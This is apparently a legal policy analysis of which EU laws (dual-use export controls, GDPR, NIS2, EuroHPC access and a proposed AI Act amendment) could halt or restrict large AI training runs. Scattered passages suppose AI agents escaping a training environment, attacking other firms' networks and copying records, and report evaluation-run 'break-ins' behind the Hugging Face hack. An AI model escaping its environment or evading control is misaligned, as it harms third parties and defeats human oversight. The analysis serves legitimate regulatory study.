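The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) extended the list of controlled items. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* says the additions included advanced computing chips such as field-programmable logic devices, whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. An exporter would have to check the technical parameters of each chip model.

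Nineteen member states have national controls under Article 9, though not all have a list. The entries Germany had notified by May 2026 cover quantum computers, equipment that works near absolute zero and technology for making an advanced type of transistor, but not AI processors. France controls quantum technology and equipment for making advanced electronics.

Lithuania bans the export of computers and chips in general, along with lathes and ball bearings, but only through its road border crossings with countries outside the EU. The ban would therefore stop processors shipped by lorry but not a file sent electronically.

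Neither the EU list nor any of these national lists appears to contain an entry for model weights, and it is unclear where one would belong. Annex I defines software as a collection of programs, and weights are numbers rather than instructions. They might count as technology, which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. In January 2025, the United States adopted a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

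Unlisted weights can still be dual-use items, since the general definition includes any software or technology with both civil and military uses. A government could then block a transfer under Article 9. Finland can require a licence for unlisted items that may be intended for a use that significantly endangers public security or its own national security. One of the Article 9 measures Germany has notified is Section 6 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which allows intervention in individual cases. Germany's economics ministry could therefore restrict the export of a particular set of weights without first listing them.

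Adding model weights to Annex I would have a limited effect, because exporters can send most listed items to the United States, Britain, Japan and several other close partners under a general authorisation. This is a standing licence that any exporter may use on certain conditions. Unless the EU excluded weights from this authorisation, an American company could transfer a model to the United States without asking for permission.

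### Renting processors to a foreign customer

If the foreign company in Run 3 rents its processors, the machines don't move, so their owner isn't exporting them. The data centre's operator would be exporting software if it let the customer abroad download listed programs, but computing power is neither software nor technology. Recital 11 of the Regulation mentions the cloud only as a place to which exporters send software and technology.

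Renting out processors might count as technical assistance, which Article 2(9) of the Regulation defines to include support for repairs, development, testing and maintenance, and "any other technical service". An operator that replaces faulty processors and helps restart the run after a crash is plausibly providing such a service. One that supplies only electricity and a login could argue that it is renting out capacity and not assisting anyone. The text doesn't settle the question, but guidance from the Commission or national authorities could.

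Even if renting counts as assistance, the operator needs a licence only in unusual cases. The assistance must relate to items listed in Annex I, and the authority must have told the operator that those items may be meant for one of the uses in Article 4. The processors may or may not be listed. Seven member states extend the rule to unlisted items, at least in part, but Germany and France aren't among them. Assistance to residents of the United States and other close partners is exempt, and most companies that might rent a European cluster for frontier training are American.

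Suppose BAFA had evidence that a company from another country was renting listed computers in Germany to train a model for designing a biological weapon. BAFA could inform the operator, which would then need a licence to continue the service. If BAFA refused the licence, the operator would have to cut the customer off, which would stop the training.

This is the only way the Regulation might halt a training run, and it would depend entirely on what the customer intended to do. A developer with no weapons project could keep training a more dangerous model in the same building. A Chinese developer working for the army would be a doubtful case, because the European Council declared the 1989 arms embargo on China, and the Regulation counts only embargoes formally imposed by the Council of ministers, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council.

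### Run 3 from the first day to the last

Suppose the foreign company in Run 3 trains its model for 290 days in a German data centre and plans to use it only at home, in a country that isn't one of the EU's close partners. The code and training data it first sends to Germany are imports, so the Regulation doesn't apply to them. Starting the computation isn't an export either, so BAFA has nothing to license at that point.

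The company may export the model long before training ends. If its engineers outside the Union can open or download a checkpoint, the company has made it available there, which counts as an export even if the original stays on the German server. The ministry could use Section 6 to prohibit this access as soon as it learned of the run, provided it could show a danger to German security.

It is unclear who the exporter would be. It could be the company, since it decides who gets access. When an exporter has no establishment in the Union, the authority where the items are located handles the licence, which here would be BAFA. But if the contract behind an export gives a foreign party the right to dispose of the items, the contracting party established in the Union counts as the exporter. The company might argue that this party is the data centre operator.

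If the operator had its seat in Luxembourg, the Luxembourg authority would decide on the licence. It would have to consult Germany, which would have ten working days to object, and a German objection would be binding.

An export ban during the run would inconvenience the company but wouldn't force it to stop. While the processors continued to adjust the weights, the company could let its engineers abroad see only the error measurements and send a few colleagues to Germany to handle the checkpoints.

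On day 290 the company wants to transfer the finished model to its home country. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, in about 27 minutes. The export ban therefore has to be in place, and the operator has to know about it, before training ends.

Customs officers could intervene only if someone tried to carry the weights out of the EU on disks. A member state can delay a suspicious export while it consults the responsible authority, which normally has ten working days to reply and at most thirty. If the authority does not act in that time, customs must release the disks.

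The company might also send the weights to Ireland first and export them from there. Germany can require a licence for the transfer to Ireland if the company or the authority knows that the weights will leave the Union, and if exporting them directly from Germany would need an individual licence. But it can't require one if somebody will process the weights in Ireland. The Regulation's test for processing comes from customs law, which was written for goods, so it is unclear whether a week of fine-tuning would count.

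Once the weights were in Ireland, the Irish authorities would need a power of their own. Article 10 lets them rely on another state's published control list. An order under Section 6 against one company isn't such a list, so Ireland would have to adopt its own measure under Article 9.

If all these precautions worked, the weights would stay in Germany, but the company could continue to train the model there. It could also run the finished model in the German data centre and let its staff abroad ask it questions without receiving a copy of the weights. The Regulation doesn't make clear whether this counts as making software available to them. If it doesn't, the company could get most of what it wanted from the model without an export.

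The company could challenge the ban in a German court. The government would have a fairly familiar case if it feared that a hostile army would use the model. A ban based on fear of losing control of the model would be harder to defend, because the government would have to explain why the model was more dangerous abroad than in a German data centre where training continued.

A government has more influence if it acts before the run. If Germany announced that it would not allow the weights to be exported, the company would probably move the run to another country rather than cancel it.

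An export ban is more useful when combined with a halt under police law. The police order would stop the processors, and the ban would make it an offence to send the latest checkpoint to a cluster outside the Union. The ban would cover a European developer too, so the government could also use it in Run 1.

### The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines

A member state can introduce an export control on its own, as the Netherlands has done. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* says that the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports to China under American pressure.

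The Dutch government announced the measure in March 2023 and required licences for certain advanced machines from that September. It did this through a ministerial order based on Article 9 of the Regulation and on a national decree that lets the minister control unlisted items for reasons of public security. The government had to notify the Commission and the other member states and give its reasons, but it didn't need their consent.

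Other states could rely on the Dutch list only after the Commission published it, which it did on 20 October 2023 in its first compilation of national control lists (University of Liège, 2023). Publication does not automatically extend a national control to other states. Belgium, for example, has no controls under Article 9. If a Belgian company bought one of the Dutch machines and tried to ship it from Antwerp to a country outside the Union, the Dutch control would apply only if the Belgian authority told the company that the machine might be meant for a use that endangered public security.

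Several governments, including France, Germany and Finland, wrote their own lists instead. The EU's 2025 update then took over many of the national entries. Finland reported that the update had replaced all but a few items on the Finnish list. The Official Journal of the European Union names eight states that had no such national controls in May 2026, including Poland and Portugal.

That update came more than two years after the Dutch order, even though the governments were dealing with large machines from a handful of manufacturers. A similar control on model weights could also start quickly in one country but spread slowly to others. The Dutch order affects AI training only indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese factories to produce advanced processors. It doesn't affect processors that are already running.

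### What the Commission can change

The Commission can't grant or refuse an export licence, or overrule the authority that does. It chairs a coordination group of member states, publishes guidance and national lists, and can sue a state that breaks the rules. Its main power is to update Annex I, the list of dual-use items, by delegated act. The Commission adopted seven delegated acts between September 2021 and December 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Six updated the list, and one removed Russia from the general authorisations.

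Article 17 lets the Commission amend Annex I only in line with commitments that the member states or the Union have accepted in international agreements and in export control regimes, which are groups of countries that agree on what to control. The most important regime for electronics is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and has Russia as a member. Adding new technologies to its list became very difficult after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

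In a white paper of January 2024, the Commission warned that separate national lists would leave gaps in the single market. It proposed common EU controls on items that the regimes had failed to agree on, a forum for political discussion among governments, and an earlier review of the Regulation, but it didn't propose that the EU should issue licences.

The 2025 update put the first of these ideas into practice. The University of Liège (2025) describes some of the update's additions as items that EU governments supported but the regimes couldn't unanimously agree on. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that no earlier update had gone beyond the regimes' decisions in this way.

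The Commission justified this by saying that member states had committed, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to control the items uniformly. An exporter might object that a promise made outside the regime's own decisions is not the kind of commitment Article 17 requires. If a court agreed, the Commission could not list model weights until countries such as Russia consented.

Updating the control list takes time even when the governments support the change. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. The Commission adopted the 2025 update on 8 September, and it entered into force 68 days later, on 15 November. A faster procedure exists only for removing destinations from a general authorisation.

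AEB's *Check your material master* reports that the next update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, appeared on 19 November 2026 and added more items. The Commission's power to adopt it had been due for renewal that September. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months beforehand. The Commission should have reported on this power by December 2025, but its report is dated 24 July 2026, after the deadline for objections.

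The Commission launched an evaluation of the Regulation in June 2026 and planned a public consultation for July. Yang (2026), in *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review of export control*, reported that the evaluation would examine controls on surveillance technology and the quality of the data that member states supply. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have proposed reforming the Regulation.

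The EU has so far taken over only part of the work of writing the control list, although Holland High Tech wrote in a headline that the EU is taking over export control. Supporters of further centralisation argue that a single government can't easily resist a superpower. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the 2025 step vital for the economic security of European companies.

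National governments are reluctant to give up the power to grant or refuse licences, which they regard as part of their responsibility for national security. A refusal can damage relations with another country or lose a local manufacturer its largest order, and governments want to make the decision because they answer to voters for the consequences. A refusal may also rest on intelligence that an ally supplied on condition that it not be shared.

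## Data-protection orders and other existing laws

In August 2024, Elon Musk's social network X agreed to stop using some of its European users' posts to train the AI model Grok, after the Irish data-protection regulator took it to court. The regulator relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to most large training runs because their data includes personal data (information about identifiable people). The AI Act's research exclusion doesn't prevent regulators from enforcing the GDPR, since Article 2(8) leaves other EU law in force. No authority appears to have interrupted training in the EU under any of the laws discussed before the GDPR.

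### The power to ban processing

Under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, a national data-protection authority can impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing means almost anything a company does with personal data, from collecting it to feeding it into a model. A company that defies an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

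The authority has to link the ban to a breach of the GDPR. In AI cases, it usually questions the company's legal basis for using the data. Developers can't easily ask hundreds of millions of people for consent, so they rely on "legitimate interest" under Article 6(1)(f). They must show that they have a lawful interest, that they need the data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

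If a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case. For Meta and X, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The lead authority has to send the others a draft of its decision, and the European Data Protection Board, where they all sit, settles disputes. The process can take years.

Under Article 66, any authority concerned can act at once in exceptional circumstances if people's rights urgently need protection, but its measure applies only on its own territory and lasts at most three months. The authority can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board should adopt within two weeks. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used Article 66 against Meta's targeted advertising in July 2023. About 15 weeks later, the Board told the Irish regulator to ban the practice throughout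 the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

### Meta and X in 2024

In March 2024, Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language model, Llama, on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. It later told users that the training would begin on 26 June. The campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 member states and asked them to use Article 66 (Pesch 2025, *AI hot mess*).

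Meta met Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 13 June and then postponed its AI training plans, according to *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), a press release from Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI). The DPC welcomed the decision the next day in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). Meta said it was "disappointed by the request", according to Scottish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention*.

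The DPC had requested the pause, not ordered it. The pause covered only the use of these posts, which Meta hadn't yet begun, so Meta could still train on other data. On 23 July, less than six weeks later, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

In September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Board for an opinion on AI training, which it received in December. The Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, depending on the circumstances. Meta then revised its plans. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes, including clearer notices, an easier objection form and measures to remove identifying details from the data. Meta's new date for starting training was 27 May 2025, and the DPC required a report on the safeguards by October.

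X began using its European users' public posts for Grok on 7 May 2024 without waiting for approval, and refused when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked it to stop or to delay the next version, according to The Journal's *Dispute between X and data watchdog over using personal data* (2024). The DPC then went to the Irish High Court, using section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 for the first time. The section lets the DPC request an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting data processing if there is an urgent need, according to its statement *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

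The Journal reports that the DPC wanted the court to stop X from using its users' personal data to develop, train or refine any AI system. X called the proposed orders "draconian" and said they would prevent it from running essential parts of the platform. On 8 August it offered only to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and the DPC accepted this much narrower restriction.

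The agreement came quickly. The Data Protection Commission (2024) dates its application to 8 August, the same day as the agreement, while the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Announced conclusion of DPC lawsuit against X's processing of personal data* has an entry for 6 August. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, said she was satisfied that the matter was urgent, because X had introduced some of its privacy protections only months after it started using the data.

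On 4 September, X promised to permanently delete the posts and not process them, and the court struck out the case. The court therefore never ruled on whether X had broken the law or whether section 134 would have supported the broader order. The undertaking didn't require X to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on the posts. Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after X agreed to the suspension.

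### The Cologne judgment and the Hamburg plan

On 12 May 2025, before Meta's new starting date, the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for a provisional ban on the training. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the ban the next day. IPRspr's *KI-Trainingsdatensatz* (2025) lists the judgment as 15 UKl 2/25.

The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, rests on a summary examination because the proceedings were urgent. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in adapting its AI to regional customs and saw no reliable alternative to using the posts. It doubted that people who had posted before 26 June 2024 could have expected Meta to use their posts this way. But these users could object or make their posts private, so the court found that their interests didn't outweigh Meta's. It also gave weight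 to the AI Act's aim of making Europe a leader in trustworthy AI.

Pesch criticises the court for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the DPC issued the night before the hearing. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but a court that has to decide within days will nearly always depend on what the company and its regulator tell it.

Hamburg's authority, which supervises Meta locally, was also preparing to act. It had only sent Meta a letter inviting comments, Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*, although noyb announced that the authority had issued an "urgency procedure" under Article 66. The procedure could have stopped training on older user data in Germany for up to three months. After the judgment, the authority dropped the plan for the sake of a consistent European position. It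 announced this on 27 May, the day Meta started training.

A Dutch foundation tried again in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where the court dismissed its application for lack of urgency.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: from the announced pause to the start of training | 14 June 2024 to 27 May 2025 | 347 |
| X: from the first use of the posts to the suspension | 7 May to 8 August 2024 | 93 |
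| X: from the suspension to the permanent undertaking | 8 August to 4 September 2024 | 27 |
| Cologne: from application to judgment | 12 to 23 May 2025 | 11 |
| Schleswig-Holstein: from application to judgment | 27 June to 12 August 2025 | 46 |

A regulator that acted as quickly as the DPC did against X would interrupt a 290-day run after 93 days, about a third of the way through. In the X case, most of that time passed before anyone went to court, so an authority that knew about the run in advance could be much faster.

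### Why the power fits a safety halt badly

A data-protection authority worried about a dangerous model would have to find something wrong with the company's use of personal data before it could ban the processing. If the company had a legal basis, protected the data and respected objections, the authority couldn't impose a ban, however dangerous the model was.

The reasoning in the Verbraucherzentrale NRW judgment also suggests that a court would not consider the risk that a model might escape its developer's control. The Cologne judges considered how the training itself affected people's privacy. They set aside harm that the finished model might cause, such as disinformation or manipulation, because it wasn't yet sufficiently foreseeable and people could take separate action against it.

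A breach may also concern only a small part of the data. Suppose a company adds European social media posts to its training data on day 100 of a 290-day run, and an authority bans their use on day 120. The company could delete the posts, return to its day-100 checkpoint and continue with other text. It would lose 20 days of computing, worth about €96 million at the price used earlier, but the resumed run would be no safer.

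A ban on all personal data would be much harder to work around. Text from the web is full of names, and the Cologne court considered it impractical to anonymise such large datasets. The ban could therefore effectively halt pre-training. But the authority would have to show that no narrower order would cure the breach, and it is unlikely to be able to do so if the complaint concerns one source of data.

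Reinforcement learning on programming tasks might involve no personal data apart from what the model has memorised. A data-protection authority's power to stop the training would then depend on whether the weights themselves are personal data. In its December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities must examine each case. Hamburg's authority had argued in July 2024 that language models don't contain personal data, but according to Pesch, it abandoned this view at the Cologne hearing.

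If a checkpoint counts as personal data, adjusting its weights further is processing personal data, even if the new training data is all program code. The Board also said that an authority may order a company to delete an unlawfully developed model if milder measures aren't enough. A developer would reply that the model is anonymous because nobody can realistically extract personal information from it, and would offer tests to prove this.

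The GDPR applies to Run 1, even though the company has nothing on the market. It also applies to Run 2, where a breach may be easier to find if the company trains on its customers' conversations. It mostly doesn't apply to Run 3 because, according to the Board's guidelines, a foreign company doesn't come under the GDPR merely by hiring a European firm to process data for it. The data centre's operator has its own duties, such as keeping personal data secure, but an authority could act against it only for neglecting those duties. The foreign company might still come under the GDPR for another reason, such as tracking the behaviour of people in the Union.

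### Whether a safety motive would be a misuse of power

An authority might find a real privacy breach in a training run that it wanted to stop for safety reasons. French, German and Irish courts, like the EU courts, can strike down an order for misuse of power. But if the breach was serious and the ban went no further than necessary to cure it, the order would probably survive even if the officials also feared the model.

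The authority would lose that protection if it kept the ban in force after the company corrected the breach. Its position would be similarly weak if it had tolerated the same practice at other companies and acted only against the one with the most capable model. Internal emails about loss of control would then help the company considerably.

A government can't order a data-protection authority to stop a training run, because Article 52 of the GDPR requires these authorities to be completely independent and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The government could give the authority evidence of a breach, but the authority would have to decide for itself whether to act.

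A data-protection authority could argue that safety is part of its task, because the GDPR protects fundamental rights in general and its recitals mention physical harm. But the harm has to come from processing personal data, and a model's ability to attack a power station depends little on whose posts it was trained on.

Privacy and safety concerns sometimes overlap. If agents broke out of a training environment and copied customer records from another company, or if a thief could extract personal data from poorly protected weights, the developer could be in breach of the GDPR's security rules. The data-protection authority could then ban the processing without using privacy as a pretext for safety. The order would be limited to security, so the developer could resume once it had isolated the cluster.

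### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon make it harder to challenge the legal basis for training. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, subject to conditions. The GDPR changes are still going through the legislative process, while the other part of the same Digital Omnibus package, which amended the AI Act, took effect in July 2026.

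The member states changed their minds about this article. In April 2026 they explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, found that the compromise text of 21 May had moved most of the article's content into a recital and dropped the unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered in return.

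The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 21 October, includes the article again, now numbered 88bis. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* describes it as a presumption that AI companies have an overriding legitimate interest. That description comes from noyb, which opposes the change, so courts may read the final wording as less favourable to AI companies. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that the governments want to open up personal data for AI training.

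Reports also conflict on whether the governments would narrow the definition of personal data. noyb says they would, while White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, says the Council kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. If those rules took more data outside the GDPR, they would further limit what an authority could ban.

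The Council also supports an exception for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in training data by accident. The May text that Barczentewicz describes required developers to try to avoid collecting such data and to erase any they found. If they couldn't reasonably erase it, for example because a model had memorised it, they had to prevent its disclosure. An authority could still act against a developer that ignored these conditions.

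None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' October article *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the changes become law, authorities and courts will continue to weigh the interests case by case.

### Cybersecurity orders to data centres

Data-protection authorities mainly deal with the company that decides how to use the data. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive of 2022, national authorities can also give orders to companies that run data centres or sell cloud computing. Each member state applies the directive through its own laws, which may be stricter.

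An authority can inspect a large operator, order it to correct poor security, and give it binding instructions on how to prevent or remedy an incident, meaning an event that compromises data or the services of a computer system. Member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If a large operator misses the deadline for correcting a fault, the authority can suspend a "certification or authorisation" for some or all of the operator's services, or ask the responsible body or a court to do so. It can also ask for the chief executive to be temporarily banned from managerial functions. The power to suspend applies only to a certificate or permit, so the authority may be unable to use it to close a data centre whose operator needs neither to run its business.

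Binding instructions are more useful. Suppose agents in Run 1 begin attacking other companies from a rented data centre. The authority could instruct the operator to cut the cluster off from the internet, since operators must also limit the effects of incidents on other services. The developer could then continue any training that didn't need a connection. If the operator couldn't isolate the cluster, the authority could probably require it to disconnect the customer altogether, which would stop the run.

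The authority could act within days. Operators must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. An authority normally lets the operator comment before it acts, but it can skip this step if the delay would hinder preventing or responding to an incident.

An authority that acted on a prediction about the next model would have a much weaker case. It would need to identify a plausible threat to computer systems and explain why ordinary security measures wouldn't contain it. Still, guarding against agents that might escape and attack networks fits the purpose of NIS2 much better than that of the GDPR, so the accusation of misuse would be less convincing.

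NIS2 is especially relevant to Run 3 because the authority can act against the European operator even if it has no power over the foreign developer. The responsible authority would be that of the member state where the operator has its main EU establishment, which may not be the state where the processors are. In Runs 1 and 2, a developer that rents its processors can also lose them if the authority acts against the operator.

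The NIS2 rules on data-centre services do not cover a developer that owns its data centre, because recital 35 excludes in-house data centres. In Run 2, the company may still come under NIS2 as a cloud provider if it sells access to its model online. In Run 1, it might count as a commercial research organisation, but such organisations face lighter supervision and no suspension.

### Access to public supercomputers

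A public body that owns the processors can decline to lend them. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU runs with participating states, buys supercomputers and awards researchers and companies time on them. The site that hosts each machine operates it. The EU's share of the computing time corresponds to its share of the costs, and the host country or countries control the rest.

The Joint Undertaking can refuse an application, since developers compete for computing time and nobody has a right to it. Its calls for applications could require safety testing or secure storage of checkpoints. A rejected company could go to the EU courts, but it would have to show that the selection was unlawful. Losing the chance of free computing time also interferes much less with a company's business than an order to switch off its own machines.

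Ending an award of computing time during a run requires a reason in the rules or in the terms the developer accepted. The host site can normally suspend an account that breaks its security rules. EuroHPC's founding regulation also lets the Union request direct access to the machines for emergencies and crisis management. If the Commission needed processors to study an escaped model, it could use this provision to take computing time from other users, although legislators didn't intend it as a way to stop their runs.

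This could matter for smaller versions of Runs 1 and 2. Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for their help with its first model in 2023. But the largest award under EuroHPC's "fast lane" for AI companies, 50,000 processor-hours, provides only about 7 × 10^22 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is less than 1% of the computation at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

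The largest machine, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 suitable processors. Running nothing else, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. The Joint Undertaking controls only about half of its time. A company that could afford a 10^27 run would almost certainly use a private cluster, so losing access to JUPITER would hardly affect it.

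Run 3 normally wouldn't qualify, because EuroHPC reserves its computing time for users from the Union and associated countries. At the planned gigafactories, however, a foreign developer could rent processors from the private owners, who are to pay most of the cost. The Joint Undertaking would have a say over the Union's share of the computing time.

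## What a new EU power to halt training would need

Parliament and the Council could write a power to halt training into EU law. Nobody would then have to stop a run using rules meant for privacy, exports or riots. The new law would have to cover models still in development, and a treaty article would have to allow the EU to adopt it.

### Changes to the AI Act

The obvious place for a power to halt training is Article 93, where it could be added alongside restriction, withdrawal and recall. That amendment alone would settle only the argument about Run 2. In Run 1, the Commission would still have no provider or general-purpose AI model to act on.

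The legislators would therefore also have to add large training runs to the activities in Article 2(1) and make an exception for them in Article 2(8). The research exception in Article 3(63) needs more care, because deleting it could make an unfinished model count as a general-purpose AI model, and its developer might have to publish a summary of the training data during the run. A separate definition of a model in training, with its own short list of duties, would avoid this. The law would also need a word such as "developer" for a company that trains a model without marketing it.

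A public institute that trains a huge model purely for science could still rely on the research exemption in Article 2(6), unless the legislators changed that too. The legislators could do little about Run 4, however they worded the Act, because the treaty reserves national security to the member states.

The Commission can't make these changes by itself. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a delegated act may supplement or amend only the non-essential parts of a law, and only where the law grants that power. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold, for example, but a lower threshold wouldn't bring a model in training within the Act. The new Article 2(13), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit some high-risk requirements where other product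 laws already give equal protection, but that is a much smaller step than deciding that the Act covers research.

In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted under a simplified procedure. It held that the legislature had to decide on the rules itself because they involved political choices and possible interference with fundamental rights. Halting a training run interferes with the freedom to conduct a business and possibly with the freedom of science, so the same objection would apply to a power to halt training created the same way. Guidelines would be an even weaker basis, because the Commission can use them only to explain how it reads existing law.

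A developer could also cite the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, which the legislators adopted in summer 2026. In recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they wrote that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved. The Commission would struggle to argue that the same legislators had meant to let it prohibit training through a guideline.

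Amending the Digital Services Act wouldn't be any easier. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law. But the law doesn't regulate how companies build or train models, as the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald points out (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### A draft halt power

A workable article could be quite short:

1. The Commission may order a developer to stop training a model above 10^25 FLOP if verified evidence shows that continuing is likely to cause death, serious injury or serious disruption of critical infrastructure in the Union, and no milder measure would prevent this in time.
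2. The order also binds the data-centre operator. It may require both companies to preserve the checkpoints and leave them where they are.
3. The order expires after 14 days. After hearing the developer, the Commission may extend it by up to three months at a time, and must state what the developer has to do before resuming.
4. An independent board reviews the evidence within ten days. If the board finds that the conditions aren't met, the Commission must lift the order. The developer may also go to the EU courts.
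5. A company that disobeys pays a daily penalty, and the member state concerned must help to enforce the order.

The threshold in clause 1 applies to the total computation that has gone into the model, so the power would cover a two-week fine-tuning run on a model that passed 10^25 FLOP long ago.

A stricter law could require a permit for every run above, say, 10^26 FLOP. The Commission would then know about each run in advance and wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous. But reviewing applications would delay many harmless runs, so a court would be less likely to find the law proportionate.

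The draft depends on evidence that the Commission can't count on getting under the present rules. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident involving an AI system as one that has led to actual harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss doesn't count. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

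Developers may also fail to notice an escape. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins only when it went back over more than 140,000 evaluation runs. A halt power would therefore need rules requiring developers to notify the Commission of every large run, whatever they planned to do with the model, and to keep logs, search them and report near misses.

Someone would also have to check those reports. Uuk reports that the researchers and campaigners who signed an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 complain that the strictest duties under the present rules depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

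The Commission is the natural decision-maker because it already has exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models, but national authorities might act faster. For AI systems, the Act already has a procedure in which one state restricts a system, other states may object, and the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. Under Article 81, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the Commission has six months to decide, or 60 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice, but for a training run it would have to decide within days.

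The review board in clause 4 would be unusual, because existing EU appeal boards mostly review decisions by agencies, not the Commission. Without it, the developer could challenge a halt only in the General Court, whose final judgment would come long after the 14 days ended.

The Digital Services Act caps daily penalties at 5% of average daily turnover, which would be too low to halt a training run. A company with €2 billion in annual turnover would pay at most about €274,000 a day, less than 6% of the €4.8 million a day it would spend renting 100,000 processors. Legislators could instead set the penalty at twice the rental price of the processors still running, or €9.6 million a day in this example.

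The Commission has no police, so clause 5 borrows from competition law. If a company resists a Commission inspection under that law, the member state must provide the necessary assistance, including police where appropriate. Requiring operators to be able to shut down a customer's run quickly would also help. Soares reports that US lawmakers have proposed something similar for developers, a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks.

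### The possible treaty articles

| TFEU article | Vote in the Council | Parliament's role | Realistic duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114, internal market | Qualified majority | Equal co-legislator | 8 months to 3 years, perhaps 3 months in an emergency |
| 122(1), economic emergencies | Qualified majority | None | 1 to 10 weeks |
| 207, trade | Qualified majority | Equal co-legislator | 2 to 5 years |
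| 215, sanctions | Unanimity on the policy, then a qualified majority | The Council informs it | Days to weeks once governments agree |
| 352, residual power | Unanimity | Must consent | 18 months or more |

A qualified majority normally means 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the Union's population. All five articles require a proposal involving the Commission, so the other institutions can't start the process without the Commission.

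The choice of article isn't free. The Court checks it against the law's aim and content, even if every government voted for the law.

### Whether a ban on training can serve the internal market

Under Article 114, Parliament and the Council may harmonise national laws to make the internal market work better. They used that article for the Omnibus and, together with an article on data protection, for the AI Act, so it's the obvious basis for an amendment.

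The Court set limits on this power in *Tobacco Advertising* (C-376/98) in 2000. An EU directive had banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products, and the Court annulled it at Germany's request. The Court held that the EU has no general power to regulate the internal market, and that differences between national laws and an abstract risk of trade barriers are not enough to justify EU legislation. The EU may legislate to prevent future barriers only if they are likely and the law is designed to prevent them.

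A ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines could have met that test, because magazines are sold across borders and differing national bans would hinder that trade. But the directive also banned advertisements on posters, parasols and hotel ashtrays, which did not help trade in those objects. Nor did it guarantee that products complying with it could circulate freely.

An opponent of a halt power would say that a training run is more like tobacco advertising on ashtrays than in magazines. Nobody is selling the unfinished model, so stopping the run doesn't help anyone to trade, and in Run 3 the finished model never reaches the Union market. The opponent would add that the power's true purpose is public safety, and that conflicting national halts are still only an abstract risk, since no member state appears to have halted a run.

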